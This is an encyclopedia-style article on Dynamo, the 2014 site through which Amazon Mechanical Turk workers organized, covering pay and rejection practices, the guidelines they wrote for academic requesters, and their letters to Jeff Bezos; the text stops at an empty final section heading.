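# Dynamo and collective action by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers

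## Mechanical Turk and the design of Dynamo

Dynamo was a website where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) organized collective action. MTurk was an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which Amazon ran from November 2005 until 30 September 2026. The workers, who called themselves Turkers, used Dynamo to propose changes to their working conditions, vote on the proposals and carry out those that drew enough support. Niloufar Salehi, then a graduate student at Stanford University, built the site in 2014 with Turkers and with colleagues at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego. Turkers ran two campaigns through Dynamo in its first six months. One produced guidelines for academics who hired on MTurk, and the other sent letters to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos.

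*We Are Dynamo* (2015), by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, who built Dynamo, gives the fullest account of the fieldwork, the software and the campaigns. Two of the paper's seven authors, Kristy Milland and a Turker who signed with the forum name Clickhappier, had worked on Mechanical Turk for a living. The others included Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, and Lilly Irani, a communication scholar at San Diego who had been building tools for Turkers since 2008. The builders were therefore judging their own work, although they are fairly open about what went wrong.

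### From task to payment

Amazon first built Mechanical Turk to find duplicate product listings in its own store, according to Silberman and Irani's *Operating an employer reputation system* (2016). Several vendors would upload the same product, and Amazon's engineers could not get software to catch the duplicates, so they made a site where employees identified them in their spare time at work. Amazon later opened the site to people outside the company and added a way to pay them.

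The unit of work was the Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. A requester, meaning anyone who posted work, made a web form with instructions and a space for the answer, set a price, and set conditions on who could take the task, such as country or past record. Requesters with a lot of work used Amazon's programming interface to have their own software post the tasks and process the answers. A Turker searched the list, opened a preview, accepted the HIT and had a fixed time to finish it. Turkers who found a task broken or too slow could return it. The requester then either approved the finished work and paid, or rejected it and paid nothing. If the requester did neither, the system approved the work after 30 days at most. Most HITs paid less than 50 cents, and Amazon charged the requester a further 20% to 45%.

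Rejection caused much of the bad feeling. Irani and Silberman asked 67 Turkers what a workers' bill of rights should contain, and 35 said that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily (*Turkopticon*, 2013). Requesters had to type in a reason for rejecting work, but "X" was enough. Amazon's terms gave requesters the rights to everything workers submitted, including rejected work, so a requester could refuse to pay for work and then use it. The same terms kept Amazon out of any dispute. There was also little point in writing to the requester, who might have thousands of workers on a single batch. One large requester told Irani and Silberman that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid.

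Requesters often automated the decision about whom to pay. A requester's program might send one photo to two workers for tagging and pay both if their tags matched. If the tags differed, the program would send the photo to a third worker and pay only the majority, so the worker who disagreed got nothing, even if that worker was right.

A rejection also reduced the worker's access to future jobs, because it lowered their approval rating, the share of their submitted HITs that requesters had approved. Many requesters set a minimum rating, and Amazon hid those tasks from anyone below it. Rejections did more damage to workers with fewer approved HITs. In *Turkopticon*, a chapter on the later history of the organizing, Irani (2025) quotes Sherry Stanley, a Turker in West Virginia who did about 80 simple HITs for one requester and had all of them rejected. For someone with 10,000 approved HITs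 and no earlier rejections, 80 rejections lower the rating to 99.2%. For someone with 400, they lower it to 83.3%, and the worker then has to raise it again by doing whatever badly paid work is still visible.

Social scientists used Mechanical Turk to run surveys and experiments, and usually wanted each person to take part only once. Computer scientists and technology companies wanted large amounts of work done. Turkers labeled the examples that machine-learning programs learn from by sorting images, transcribing snippets of audio, or clicking along the edges of objects in a photograph of a room to help a robot's vision software navigate. Some of the biggest customers were hard to recognize. Google posted speech-recognition work as "Project Endor", and LinkedIn's business-card tasks came through an intermediary under the name "Oscar Smith". Workers could more easily complain about academic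 requesters, who normally belonged to a university with an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves research on people.

### Contractors without a minimum wage

To work on Mechanical Turk, people had to agree that they were independent contractors. US minimum-wage law covers employees, so under that agreement nobody owed Turkers an hourly minimum. In an analysis of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers, reported by The Atlantic (2018), median earnings were about $2 an hour, and only 4% of the workers made more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Kotaro Hara, the analysis's lead author, attributed much of the shortfall to unpaid time spent looking for tasks and waiting for pages to load.

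Irani and Silberman pointed out in 2013 that no court had tested whether Turkers were legally contractors, and that in 1985 a court had ruled that people doing similar work were employees. In that case, a company sent home workers cards with people's names on them and paid them per card to look up the phone numbers. The court found that the minimum wage applied. In 2012 an Oregon worker, Christopher Otey, made much the same argument when he sued CrowdFlower, a company that passed its clients' tasks on to Turkers. The parties settled in July 2015, so the case did not decide the status of Turkers in general. Irani adds that a Turker's case would have been harder than an Uber driver's, because a Turker worked for many requesters at once and might have had to show that Amazon and the requester were joint employers.

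Contractor status also made it risky for Turkers to use the usual remedy of setting a common rate together, as dockworkers once did through their hiring halls. US antitrust law treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so Turkers who did this could have faced accusations of price fixing.

### What Turkers had already built

Turkers worked at home and rarely if ever met, but many talked to each other online throughout the working day. On forums such as Turker Nation, MTurk Grind and several sections of Reddit, they shared well-paid HITs as they appeared, sometimes in daily threads of more than a thousand messages. They also taught newcomers which jobs to avoid and wrote small programs that improved Amazon's pages. Silberman and Irani describe finding a forum as the turning point for people who went on to make significant money.

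The two had also built Turkopticon, a website and browser extension for reviewing requesters, which they launched in January 2009. Workers scored a requester on pay, fairness, speed of payment and communication, and added a comment. The extension put the average scores next to the requester's name in Amazon's task list, so Turkers saw them before accepting a task. By January 2016, Turkopticon held 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters. In a 2014 experiment, economists found that effective wages were about 40% higher with requesters who had good Turkopticon reputations than with the rest.

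This helped workers individually, as each avoided a bad requester, but it did not change Amazon's rules. Irani later concluded that a decade of reviews had not grown into organized pressure on the company, and that Amazon had in effect left volunteers to look after its workers.

### Why organizing was hard

Salehi and colleagues spent more than a year studying what kept Turk workers from acting collectively. They read public forums, posted surveys as HITs, and talked with over 100 people by email, private message and online chat. Casual workers who never visited a forum probably influenced the findings less than regular forum users did.

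Turkers acted together well when they didn't have to agree with one another. Members of one forum raised about $200 so that a family in trouble could give their young daughter a Christmas. Each person chose whether to give five dollars, and no one kept a list of who did. Collective efforts broke down when a group had to reach a common position or divide up a burden.

Part of the difficulty was the makeup of the workforce. New people joined every day, some stayed for less than a week, and a "job" with any one requester might last minutes. Nobody could send a message to every Turker, and no organization could make decisions on their behalf. Nobody knew how many Turkers there were. Amazon claimed more than 500,000 in 2011, while the outside estimates that Silberman and Irani collected include 50,000 "active" workers and about 7,300 that a requester could reach.

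The forums might have filled the gap, but their communities distrusted one another. Several had formed when members quarreled and left another forum, and each had its own idea of what pay a good Turker should accept and how much to complain. Members accused each other of running multiple accounts or secretly working with requesters. Turkers called the worst of these fights "mega-drama", and old ones were easy to find because the forums archived everything.

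Workers also expected Amazon to retaliate, and suspension ended a Turker's income from the site. When the team asked about registration, one worker suspected that collecting worker IDs would make it easy for Amazon to serve a subpoena, "so they know who to suspend". Others worried about what would happen if organizing succeeded, because better wages could drive requesters away and publicity could bring in lawmakers.

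Most of the Turkers the team spoke with thought a union was impractical. Many had come to Mechanical Turk because it let them work on their own terms, and they doubted that a single voice could represent them. But in the earlier bill-of-rights survey, several respondents had asked for a union, and several others had brought one up only to say they didn't want it.

In the blog post *online labor markets and the failure to compete*, Ali Alkhatib recalls that the researchers first focused on a single requester whose very low pay seemed to be dragging down the whole market. They proposed that Turkers protest by deliberately and systematically doing bad work, so that everything this requester got back would be useless. Turkers hated the idea, probably because a batch of rejections would hurt their ratings, though Alkhatib does not give their reasons. The team dropped the plan and decided that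 the workers should come up with the actions.

### How the site worked

Workers joined Dynamo through a HIT that the team posted on Mechanical Turk. Only workers with more than 100 approved HITs could accept it, and each received a code that would register one account. This was meant to ensure that members were Turk workers. Turkopticon had no such check, and requesters had been caught there writing glowing reviews of themselves.

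The team kept no record connecting worker IDs to Dynamo accounts. Amazon could presumably still see who had taken the registration HIT, since it ran on Amazon's system, but not which of those people had written a particular post. This arrangement also made Dynamo depend on Amazon's system to register new members. Alkhatib told Silberman and Irani that Amazon had disabled this registration method by November 2015.

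The site offered new members random usernames made of an adjective and an animal, such as light_dragonfly or excited_iguana, and they could keep drawing until they got one they liked. The random names protected members from Amazon and requesters. They also hid which forum each member came from, so people could not dismiss a proposal because it came from a known member of a rival forum. The designers feared losing existing friendships along with the feuds. In practice, members of each forum privately told one another what they were doing on Dynamo, and public debate across forums was friendlier than it had been elsewhere.

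Members proposed ideas in at most 140 characters, a limit that suited people who lost money whenever they stopped to read. Others voted each idea up or down, and the site opened a forum thread for longer discussion. Workers could therefore take part whether they had ten seconds to vote or an evening to draft. An idea became a campaign once it had 25 upvotes, provided that upvotes outnumbered downvotes.

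Once an idea became a campaign, Dynamo subscribed everyone who had voted for it to the campaign's discussion thread, along with anyone who posted there later. Members could write documents together on a wiki under their Dynamo names. They could also add a button to the site for a specific action, such as signing a statement, and the page then displayed a count such as "light_dragonfly and 170 others". The Dynamo team sent occasional emails summarizing what had happened and what needed doing. These tools did not reach all Turkers, but they gave each campaign a reliable way to contact people who had already expressed interest in it.

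The letters to Bezos went through the whole process. The idea started as a proposal that Turkers tell Amazon's chief executive who they were, and it became a campaign in early October 2014 with 50 upvotes from members. This was twice the stated threshold, a difference Salehi and colleagues do not explain. Those who had voted for it were now subscribers and received regular emails as the discussion went on. Turkers then wrote their letters, and those willing to go public posted them on a page of the Dynamo site. Supporters also promoted the campaign on their own forums through daily threads and banners. The wiki and the signature button were more useful for the academic guidelines, which needed a shared text and a list of names.

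### Unities without unions

Dynamo's designers wanted to create "unities without unions". A union speaks for a whole workforce and needs most of it to join, whereas Dynamo was for groups "just large enough to take action" on one issue, which could break up afterwards. The researchers called these groups publics, the philosopher John Dewey's term for people who come together because the same problem affects them. Two Turkers could disagree about fair pay and still sign the same complaint about a badly run experiment. Irani and Silberman had built Turkopticon on a similar principle, looking for common causes among workers who shared few values or circumstances.

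Dynamo's designers wanted a small number of motivated people rather than a large membership. They especially wanted people with standing in more than one forum, who could carry ideas between them. Given the turnover and the impossibility of contacting everyone, probably no other approach would have been feasible in 2014.

The voting rule raises an awkward question about consent. Twenty-five votes could launch a campaign that would affect tens of thousands of workers who had never heard of Dynamo. The votes showed whether an idea had enough supporters to carry it out, but not whether Turkers in general wanted it. If a campaign annoyed Amazon or scared off requesters, workers who had stayed out of it would lose income too. Salehi and colleagues acknowledge that people who depend on the marketplace can't avoid a campaign's effects by declining to take part.

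### The launch and the first six months

Sources conflict on when Dynamo opened. Weird Things' *how scientists helped create a digital labor union* (2015) gives March 2014, but it also describes Dynamo as a place to warn other workers about bad clients, which is a description of Turkopticon. *We Are Dynamo* gives no launch date, but it places the launch some weeks after an academic began an experiment on Turkopticon, which Silberman and Irani date to the summer of 2014. Its six-month usage figures count the letters as an active campaign, which they became in October, and the paper mentions coverage in The Guardian from 3 December. Counting back six months from then gives June or July. The site cannot have opened much later, because version 1.0 of the guidelines, which were written on Dynamo's wiki, was frozen on 20 August, according to Turkopticon (2014). July 2014 is the best guess. A March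 opening would require a quiet trial period that none of the builders mentions.

In six months, 470 Turkers registered on Dynamo. The site had more than 5,800 unique visitors and 32,000 views, so roughly one visitor in twelve signed up. Some of the rest were presumably researchers or journalists, who could not register. The 470 were just under 1% of the estimated 50,000 active workers. This was a respectable start for a new site with a much more demanding purpose than Turkopticon, which after seven years had around 1,000 people writing reviews in an average month.

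Members proposed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. The others included a written history of Mechanical Turk, a public archive of messages between Turkers and requesters, a marketplace run by workers, and a worker-run alternative to "Masters", a status that Amazon gave to certain workers using unpublished criteria. Another proposal, which only Amazon could grant, was to stop showing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that check whether a user is human, to people who had completed 10,000 HITs. Turkers did not need anyone's permission to write rules for academic researchers, and the experiment on Turkopticon had just given them a reason to write some.

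## The guidelines for academic requesters

Three economists at the University of Minnesota ran the experiment on Turkopticon to measure how much a good reputation helps an employer recruit. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) describes how they opened 36 requester accounts under invented names. They gave 12 of the accounts good reviews on Turkopticon and 12 bad ones, all modelled on reviews of real requesters, and left 12 with none. Over three days the accounts took hourly turns posting the same 20-cent task, to list the alcoholic drinks on a picture of a grocery receipt. Requesters with good reviews attracted workers about 50% faster than those with no reviews, and twice as fast as those with bad ones.

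Turkopticon's maintainers had already refused to allow an experiment on the site. In *Human-Centered Computing and the Future of Work*, Silberman (2015) recalls a long email exchange with one of the economists earlier in 2014. The maintainers said that nobody could manipulate the site for research, but that its average ratings were available, and perhaps anonymized reviews if Turkers did not object. The exchange lapsed, and in July workers began reporting dozens of suspicious requesters and reviewers. Some thought Turkopticon was under attack and stopped working because they no longer knew which reviews to trust.

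On the last afternoon, a worker posted a list of the 24 reviewed requesters on Reddit and suggested that fake accounts had written the reviews. About an hour later, the economists contacted the workers, explained the experiment and promised to pay everyone. The Turkers who later wrote the guidelines estimated that people had spent a total of at least 50 hours over two days tracing the accounts. At $6 an hour, the minimum rate in the guidelines, that time was worth $300, compared with the about $328 the economists owed for all 1,641 receipts that workers processed.

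The researchers' IRB had approved the study. Two Turkopticon moderators complained formally to the IRB. The researchers apologized, but Silberman knew of no formal action that followed. An IRB that considered only the receipt task would have found little to object to, since the task was harmless and everyone got paid. But the study harmed people who relied on the reviews, whether or not they ever opened one of the fake HITs. According to the guidelines, neither the researcher nor the IRB had understood this. Invented reviews damaged the trust that made the ratings useful, and the hours workers spent anxiously investigating harmed them just as unpaid wages would have.

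Turkers had other reasons to think that IRBs knew little about their situation. Turkopticon's *Basics of how to be a good requester*, a page of the guidelines, notes that many universities seemed to exempt online surveys from some or all ethical review. Some IRBs advised researchers that answering a worker's message within seven days was prompt, but a Turker with a question about a half-finished HIT needed an answer within minutes or hours.

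The economists had a scientific reason to run an experiment. Real requesters with good reviews differ from the others in many ways, so existing ratings could not have isolated the effect of reputation as cleanly. The results also supported Turkopticon, and Silberman and Irani later called the experiment "ethically fraught but instructive". But none of this explains why the economists went ahead on a site whose operators had refused. In September 2014 the maintainers warned researchers in Turkopticon's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2014) that using the site did not imply consent to being a research subject.

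### The rules and the reasons for them

A group of Turkopticon's maintainers and users proposed written rules for academics, and Turkers drafted them on Dynamo's wiki. The drafting and the first push for signatures took just over a month. Turkopticon (2014) hosts the text of version 1.1, dated 2 October 2014. The drafters hoped that IRBs would use the guidelines when deciding which studies to approve. They also asked researchers to include Amazon's terms of service in their IRB applications, so that the IRB could see what Amazon prohibited.

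The guidelines asked researchers to give their full names, university and department. They also asked for an email address for the IRB, because a phone call could cost a worker money. Turkers were more willing to work for an unfamiliar requester if they knew it was an academic, because they then had somewhere to complain. Anonymity could also hurt the research. Turkers avoided one project on spam filters and gave it bad reviews because they suspected that spammers had posted it.

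Time estimates mattered because Turkers used them to work out the hourly rate. The drafters told researchers to estimate for a careful person new to the task and then err on the high side, since experts underestimate how long novices need. When a survey took longer than estimated, some workers rushed through the rest, while others returned it in protest and lost the pay.

The drafters thought seven days should be enough to approve work, though Amazon allowed 30. Some requesters had compared the wait to the time between paychecks. The drafters replied that employees know their paycheck is coming, while Turkers were waiting to learn whether the requester would pay them at all.

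The privacy rules told researchers not to require email addresses, birth dates, real names or Facebook logins. Requesters could already message workers through Mechanical Turk, and one requester had carelessly exposed hundreds of workers' email addresses. Amazon also prohibited HITs that required software downloads. Workers had become warier of downloads in 2014, when they learned of an academic study that tested how little money would persuade Turkers to install a program posing as malware.

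Researchers were to reject work only as a last resort. They were to announce in advance anything that would trigger an automatic rejection, and to pay some workers to test their attention checks, the questions that show whether someone is reading. They were not to reject people merely for disagreeing with the majority. Completion codes, which workers copied from the end of a survey into Mechanical Turk to prove they had finished, caused many avoidable rejections. Some requesters generated random codes, failed to save them correctly, and then rejected large numbers of workers for entering supposedly wrong codes.

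Requesters had 30 days to reverse a rejection. If they sent a bonus instead, the worker got the money but the rejection stayed on their record. Researchers who doubted a worker's answers could also pay for them and leave them out of the analysis. In *Taking A HIT* (2016), 437 of 1,092 comments from Turkers on Amazon's participation agreement dealt with the risk of rejection.

Researchers could do even more damage by blocking workers, often without realizing it. Some blocked everyone who had taken a survey, to prevent repeat responses. Amazon could suspend workers whom requesters had blocked, and the suspension was usually permanent. The drafters listed free tools that would safely exclude earlier participants. Asking workers to remember which surveys they had taken was not a good substitute, because they took so many. PBS's *Inside Amazon's Hidden Science Factory* reports David Rand's finding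 that the typical Turker completed more studies in a week than the typical undergraduate did in a lifetime.

Some researchers used an unpaid questionnaire to find people who fit their criteria, so those who didn't qualify earned nothing. The drafters wanted researchers to pay a small fee to everyone who completed the questionnaire, and more to those who went on to the full survey.

The rule against experimenting on worker forums came directly from the events of July. False information on a forum could cost Turkers income. Anyone who wanted to study a forum was to talk to its administrators first and plan research that would also benefit workers.

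### The complaint procedure

Researchers were not obliged to follow these rules, but they answered to their universities, so the drafters based a complaint procedure on that accountability. Turkopticon's *Communication with requester* supplies template emails for the early steps. A worker first wrote to the requester, assuming the breach was accidental, to identify the rule and suggest a fix. If the requester did not cooperate, a second email warned that the worker and others would complain to the institutional review board (IRB) in about three days. The third email went to the IRB, which could ask the researcher to pause the study.

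Turkopticon's *About the project* adds that in serious cases, if the IRB failed to respond adequately, the worker could write to the researcher's colleagues or to university administrators, though only sparingly. The caution was sensible, since a letter to colleagues can damage a researcher's reputation before anyone has established what happened. The drafters also worried that an unnecessary IRB complaint could make it harder for everyone at that university to use Mechanical Turk, which would leave Turkers with less work.

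An IRB could get workers paid. In one case, a researcher rejected a worker's 50-minute, $5 survey because the worker had not checked a box on the consent form. The IRB received three similar complaints about the study and advised the researcher to accept and pay for all the HITs. The survey's rate of $6 an hour met the guidelines' minimum.

### Six dollars or $7.25

Version 1.1 sets the minimum at $0.10 a minute, or $6 an hour, which is $1.25 below the hourly federal minimum wage. The drafters said many workers considered this the ethical minimum. They added that there were excellent arguments for paying more, and that workers' ideas of fair pay ranged from $6 to $22 an hour. They wrote that a task paying less than the minimum was likely to draw on very vulnerable people and amounted to coercion. Exploitation would be a better word, since a requester who offers five cents a minute is not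 threatening anyone. Research ethicists have traditionally worried more about the opposite problem, that a large payment will tempt people into risks they would otherwise refuse.

A stricter rule also circulated under Dynamo's name. Bureau of Economic Interpretation's *Payment on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, a 2017 form letter to researchers who had published papers, quotes the guidelines' definition of underpayment as "anything less than the current federal minimum wage". The letter links to the guidelines' separate page on fair payment, but the letter is the only evidence for that wording. Turkopticon's *Fair payment*, a later copy of the page, describes the minimum wage more loosely, as a common benchmark for fair pay. A researcher who paid $6.50 an hour could therefore have met the standard in version 1.1 and still have received the letter.

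Suppose a researcher prices a survey at $1.20 and expects it to take 12 minutes. On that estimate it pays $6 an hour. If workers actually need 18 minutes, it pays only $4. The guidelines' remedy was to send everyone a bonus afterwards, based on the mean or median time. The size of the bonus depends on the hourly rate that the researcher is trying to reach:

| Hourly rate | Pay due for 18 minutes | Bonus on top of $1.20 |
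|---|---|---|
| $6.00 (version 1.1) | $1.80 | $0.60 |
| $7.25 (federal minimum) | $2.18 | $0.98 |
| $9.32 (Washington state minimum, 2014) | $2.80 | $1.60 |
| $11.00 (Massachusetts minimum, 2017) | $3.30 | $2.10 |

One requester did this unexpectedly in July 2014, using the Washington rate. Amazon made it difficult. According to *Responsible Research with Crowds* (Silberman, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2018), requesters had to send bonuses one at a time or use command-line tools that most of them could not operate.

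None of these rates accounts for the unpaid time workers spent finding HITs, taking qualification tests and writing to requesters. Someone who worked 40 minutes of each hour on HITs paying ten cents a minute earned $4 an hour before self-employment tax. TurkerView, a later review site, allowed for this tax in its 2020 pay scale, which classed anything below the federal minimum wage plus 15%, or about $8.34 an hour, as underpaid.

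Under the guidelines, international pay depended on whom researchers recruited. Researchers who opened a study to the whole world should pay "the same wage in India as they do in Indiana". Those who restricted a study to emerging economies could pay what was fair in those countries. This protected American workers from being undercut within a single study, but it also let a requester pay Indians less for the same task by excluding Americans. The drafters were somewhat torn about foreign workers, and partly blamed the survival of low-paying requesters on the many people abroad who found those rates acceptable.

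### Signatures and recognition

When Salehi and colleagues wrote up the campaign, 171 Turkers and 45 researchers had signed the guidelines. By 2017 the Bureau of Economic Interpretation put the total at almost 200 workers and dozens of researchers, which means few Turkers had signed since.

The guidelines still reached people who never signed them. Members of one forum added a line to their posts asking whether others had signed, and Turkers noticed an academic's survey that ended with recommendations from Dynamo. A requester shared the code for an Academic Requester Infobox, a panel displaying the identifying details specified in the guidelines. At least one IRB presentation on Mechanical Turk linked to the guidelines.

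Amazon recommended the guidelines to new requesters on its official Mechanical Turk blog and credited them to "a community of Worker customers". This was welcome publicity and required very little of Amazon, because the guidelines called for researchers to pay more and reject less work and did not change Amazon's own rules.

*Responsible Research with Crowds*, which appeared in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, went further on pay. Silberman, Irani, the Turker Rochelle LaPlante and their coauthors wanted researchers to pay at least the minimum wage where the researcher was located, so a researcher in Boston would have the same minimum rate for workers everywhere. Several of them also had a mistake of their own to correct. They had surveyed Turkers in 2008 and 2009 and reported average earnings below $2 an hour, and other researchers had then cited the figure to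 justify paying about that much. The paper supported the new standard partly by saying that workers had requested it, citing *We Are Dynamo*, although version 1.1 of the guidelines had asked for less.

### Whether researchers paid more

Researchers could cite or sign the guidelines without following them. Compliance would have shown in how much they paid, how often they rejected work and how quickly they approved it, but signing did not require them to report any of this.

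The analysis that put median earnings at about $2 an hour used data from September 2014 to January 2017, according to The Register's *Reminder* (2017), so all the data came after the first version of the guidelines. In the full paper, *Data Driven Analysis of Workers Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (2018), Hara and colleagues also found that the average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but that low-paying requesters posted much more of the work, so most workers could still be paid very little. The study cannot show whether academics improved, because it included companies as well as universities and had no matching figures from before 2014, but it does rule out a general rise to $6 an hour.

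The evidence on academics is discouraging, though less precise. Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock wrote in *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* (2021) that many researchers at US universities paid below the federal minimum wage, and that wages had not meaningfully increased despite growing awareness of the problem. They were promoting a pay pledge, which gave them a reason to stress how bad things were. But Silberman had spent more than a decade trying to improve conditions on Mechanical Turk and would presumably have been glad to report progress. The guidelines probably changed how some conscientious researchers treated Turkers, without much effect on what academics in general paid.

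Some of the underpayment was accidental, and software could correct it. *Fair Work* (Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein, 2019) presented a tool that requesters could add to a HIT with one line of code. Workers reported how long the task had taken, and the tool combined their answers and automatically paid a bonus if the rate fell below a minimum wage. Its estimates of the right payment were more accurate than the requesters' own. The tool automated the tedious part of the bonus rule, but only for requesters who had already decided to pay properly.

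The Crowdsourcing Wage Pledge, which Johnston and colleagues were promoting, asked researchers to commit publicly to a minimum hourly wage for a particular project. Most respondents to their 2018 and 2021 surveys of academic users said they would be willing to do so. People who answer a survey about fair pay are probably more willing than other academic users, and the pledge, like Dynamo's guidelines, was voluntary.

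In 2022 a group of researchers and data workers at Georgia Tech proposed that conferences and journals require academics who used crowd workers to produce machine-learning data to submit a cover sheet with their papers. The sheet would describe how they had hired and treated those workers. The group drew on Dynamo's guidelines for its contents, and wanted it to be compulsory because no system existed to make researchers follow the guidelines.

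## The letters to Jeff Bezos

Academics could adopt the guidelines on their own, but only Amazon could change how Mechanical Turk handled disputes, paid its workers or described them to customers. In 2014 Kristy Milland, a 35-year-old full-time Turker who managed the forum Turker Nation, started a letter-writing campaign to tell Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, who the workers were. In her own letter, quoted at length in The Verge's *Amazon's Mechanical Turkers want to be recognized as 'actual human beings'*, she described herself as an entrepreneur, university student, mother and wife who relied on Mechanical Turk to save her family from foreclosure.

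Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence". A requester's software could send a question and get an answer as if from another program, although a person had produced it. The site took its name from a fake chess-playing machine of the 18th century with a human player hidden inside. Milland thought requesters had come to see the workers as software and paid them accordingly. Some requesters told Turkers to be thankful for anything near the minimum wage. Milland asked Bezos to stop selling Turkers as an algorithm and to present them as highly skilled people with families to support.

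Her argument assumed that requesters would pay better if they could picture the person doing the task. Some probably would have, but academics who ran surveys on Mechanical Turk knew that people were answering them, and many still paid very little.

Turkers had good reasons to write to Bezos in particular. The Nation's *How Crowdworkers Became the Ghosts in the Digital Machine*, published earlier in 2014, calls Mechanical Turk a "Jeff project", meaning that Bezos took a special interest in it and worked closely with its managers. His email address was also well known. According to Brad Stone's book *The Everything Store*, which The Verge cites, Bezos regularly read customers' complaints and often forwarded them to employees, adding only a question mark. Turkers had few other ways to get Amazon's attention. Clay Hamilton, who took part in the campaign, told The Verge that a requester had given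 out fake completion codes and then ignored all his messages, and that Amazon had refused to get involved.

Bezos had a habit of reading emails from customers, though, and on Mechanical Turk the customers were the requesters. Stone's book also describes him as treating workers as expendable. The organizers were betting that he would read a Turker's email as he would a shopper's. Still, email was free, and workers could each write their own without first agreeing on a shared text.

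### A positive introduction

The organizers asked writers to convey that Turkers are human beings and skilled workers, and that they need better communication with requesters and with Amazon. They suggested that people describe their families, their pay, the time they spent on the site and why they had chosen it. They also asked for a positive tone. "This is not an airing of grievances, this is an introduction," the instructions read. Participants posted drafts on the campaign's forum, where others edited them. One reader told a writer to say more about themselves and why they did the work. Another advised cutting all quotations from requesters and explaining instead how Amazon's qualifications had helped the writer's career.

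The organizers were also responding to the press, which tended to present Turkers as victims. The Nation's article, for example, follows Stephanie Costello, who lived in a trailer at the edge of a desert town and made about $150 for a 60-hour week, and Laura Henderson (a pseudonym), who gave up Turking and moved into a homeless shelter. One participant in the letter campaign wanted Turkers to describe the work themselves "rather than being cast as a sweatshop of exploited dupes".

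People understandably disliked reading about themselves in this way. But Costello's $2.50 an hour was not unusual. The later analysis of 3.8 million tasks put median earnings at about $2 an hour, and Milland was one of its six authors, as The Register notes. The letter writers may have been truthful about their own lives while giving a misleading picture of what most workers earned.

Milland's letter had a related weakness. She wrote that she did not work for $1.45 an hour or live in a developing country. This corrected a stereotype about Turkers, but some Turkers did live in developing countries, and some earned about that much. An appeal based on education and skill could leave them out, even though they had the same claim to respect and the campaign's first point, that Turkers are human beings, applied to them too.

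Some workers worried about drawing attention to Mechanical Turk. One supporter of better conditions warned on Dynamo that if Turkers shouted too loudly, they might attract lawmakers and endanger the whole system. The Nation had reported a similar fear from Rachael Jones, a Minnesota Turker who had completed 110,000 HITs and made about $8 an hour while looking after her children. Jones said she loved the work, and she feared that a ruling against CrowdFlower, in the lawsuit over whether its workers were employees, could "really crush the crowdworking market". Miriam Cherry, a law professor who thought companies were exploiting these workers, also feared that a judge or legislature might regulate the work out of existence.

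The positive tone only partly addressed this worry. The organizers asked Amazon for voluntary improvements and made no requests of Congress. But they wanted newspaper coverage, and they could not control how legislators would react to a story about people earning $2 an hour.

### Who wrote, and what they asked for

Organizers raised $60 to publicize the campaign through a HIT on Mechanical Turk, which paid workers to take a three-minute break and read about Dynamo and the letters. Salehi and colleagues do not report the pay per worker. At the guidelines' minimum of ten cents a minute, plus Amazon's 2014 fee of 10%, the money would have covered about 180 people.

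In *'If he just knew who we were'*, Panteli, Rapti and Scholarios (2019) examined the 31 letters that were public when the campaign ended in January 2015. Thirty people wrote them, with Milland writing two. Six of the writers were Indian, one was Canadian and the rest were American. Their ages ranged from the twenties to the sixties, and their occupations included carer and medic. The letters averaged about 300 words. The researchers also read the posts on the campaign's forum, which together were roughly as long as all the letters combined.

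The study was about these workers' attachment to requesters, to one another and to the platform. The three researchers coded the material separately and then worked towards agreement, using four categories of bond from earlier management research. In acquiescence, a worker stays because there is no alternative. In an instrumental bond, the worker stays to keep something they would lose by leaving, such as flexible hours. Commitment means the worker has chosen to dedicate themselves to the other party, and identification means the other party has become part of how the worker sees themselves. One person could have several of these bonds at once, even with the same party.

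Most writers seemed resigned to how requesters treated them. They put up with low pay and rejections for extra income or work they could do at home. Some had better experiences, including a man who could no longer practice his profession after major surgery and had found other employment through requesters he met on the site.

Many of the same people wrote warmly about Mechanical Turk. A mother of three had joined to give her children a better life and had "grown to love it", partly because of the friendly people she had met. A 68-year-old retiree with a PhD had started Turking out of loneliness after her husband died. She belonged to Turker Nation, where members also helped each other with personal problems. In all but five of the letters, the writers mentioned other Turkers, and they were strongly attached to this community. None of the writers said they planned to leave.

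The writers expressed resignation towards requesters but affection for the platform, even though Amazon had written the rules that let requesters withhold payment. They mostly treated Amazon as a party that could intervene on their behalf. They asked for ways to communicate with the company and with requesters, a formal grievance process, better features for workers, and secure and efficient payment in India. One writer pointed out that Amazon had ways to rate its sellers and asked why Mechanical Turk had nothing similar. Another wanted a dedicated support team.

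Seven letters were wholly positive. The Verge describes a particularly grateful one from Orlando, a 26-year-old graduate in California. He had made only $500 on the site, but he listed what it meant to his family, including three weeks of daycare and a month's groceries. Mechanical Turk had also let him quit a weekend job and spend more time with his daughter.

These seven letters do not show that a quarter of Turkers had no complaints, because the organizers had asked for positive letters and other participants had edited the drafts. Bezos also ran the company that could suspend the writers' accounts. Dynamo's random usernames gave little protection to people who published details of their health and families, so the most frightened workers probably did not write. Panteli and colleagues treat the letters as attempts to persuade and acknowledge that their findings reflect this group of activists.

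The other 24 letters are better evidence of grievances, because workers raised problems in them despite the instruction to stay positive. The third point did, however, invite them to ask for better communication. The letters' affection for Mechanical Turk was probably not just flattery. Panteli and colleagues cite a separate survey of 203 Turkers, more than half of whom described their relationship with the platform positively, some in terms of loyalty or mutual respect. The letters show that a worker could feel both loyal and exploited, but a sample of thirty volunteers cannot show how common that was.

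The 2015 Dynamo paper gives a smaller total of 21 Turkers who had posted letters, because Salehi and colleagues counted while the campaign was still running. The campaign had stalled at six letters before organizers revived it, and activity rose again after The Guardian covered it in December. Nine more people posted letters before the campaign ended, bringing the total to 30. Neither total includes people who emailed Bezos without publishing their letters, though Salehi and colleagues expected that there were some. The 30 public writers were about 6% of the 470 Turkers who had registered on Dynamo in its first six months.

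### Publicity and replies

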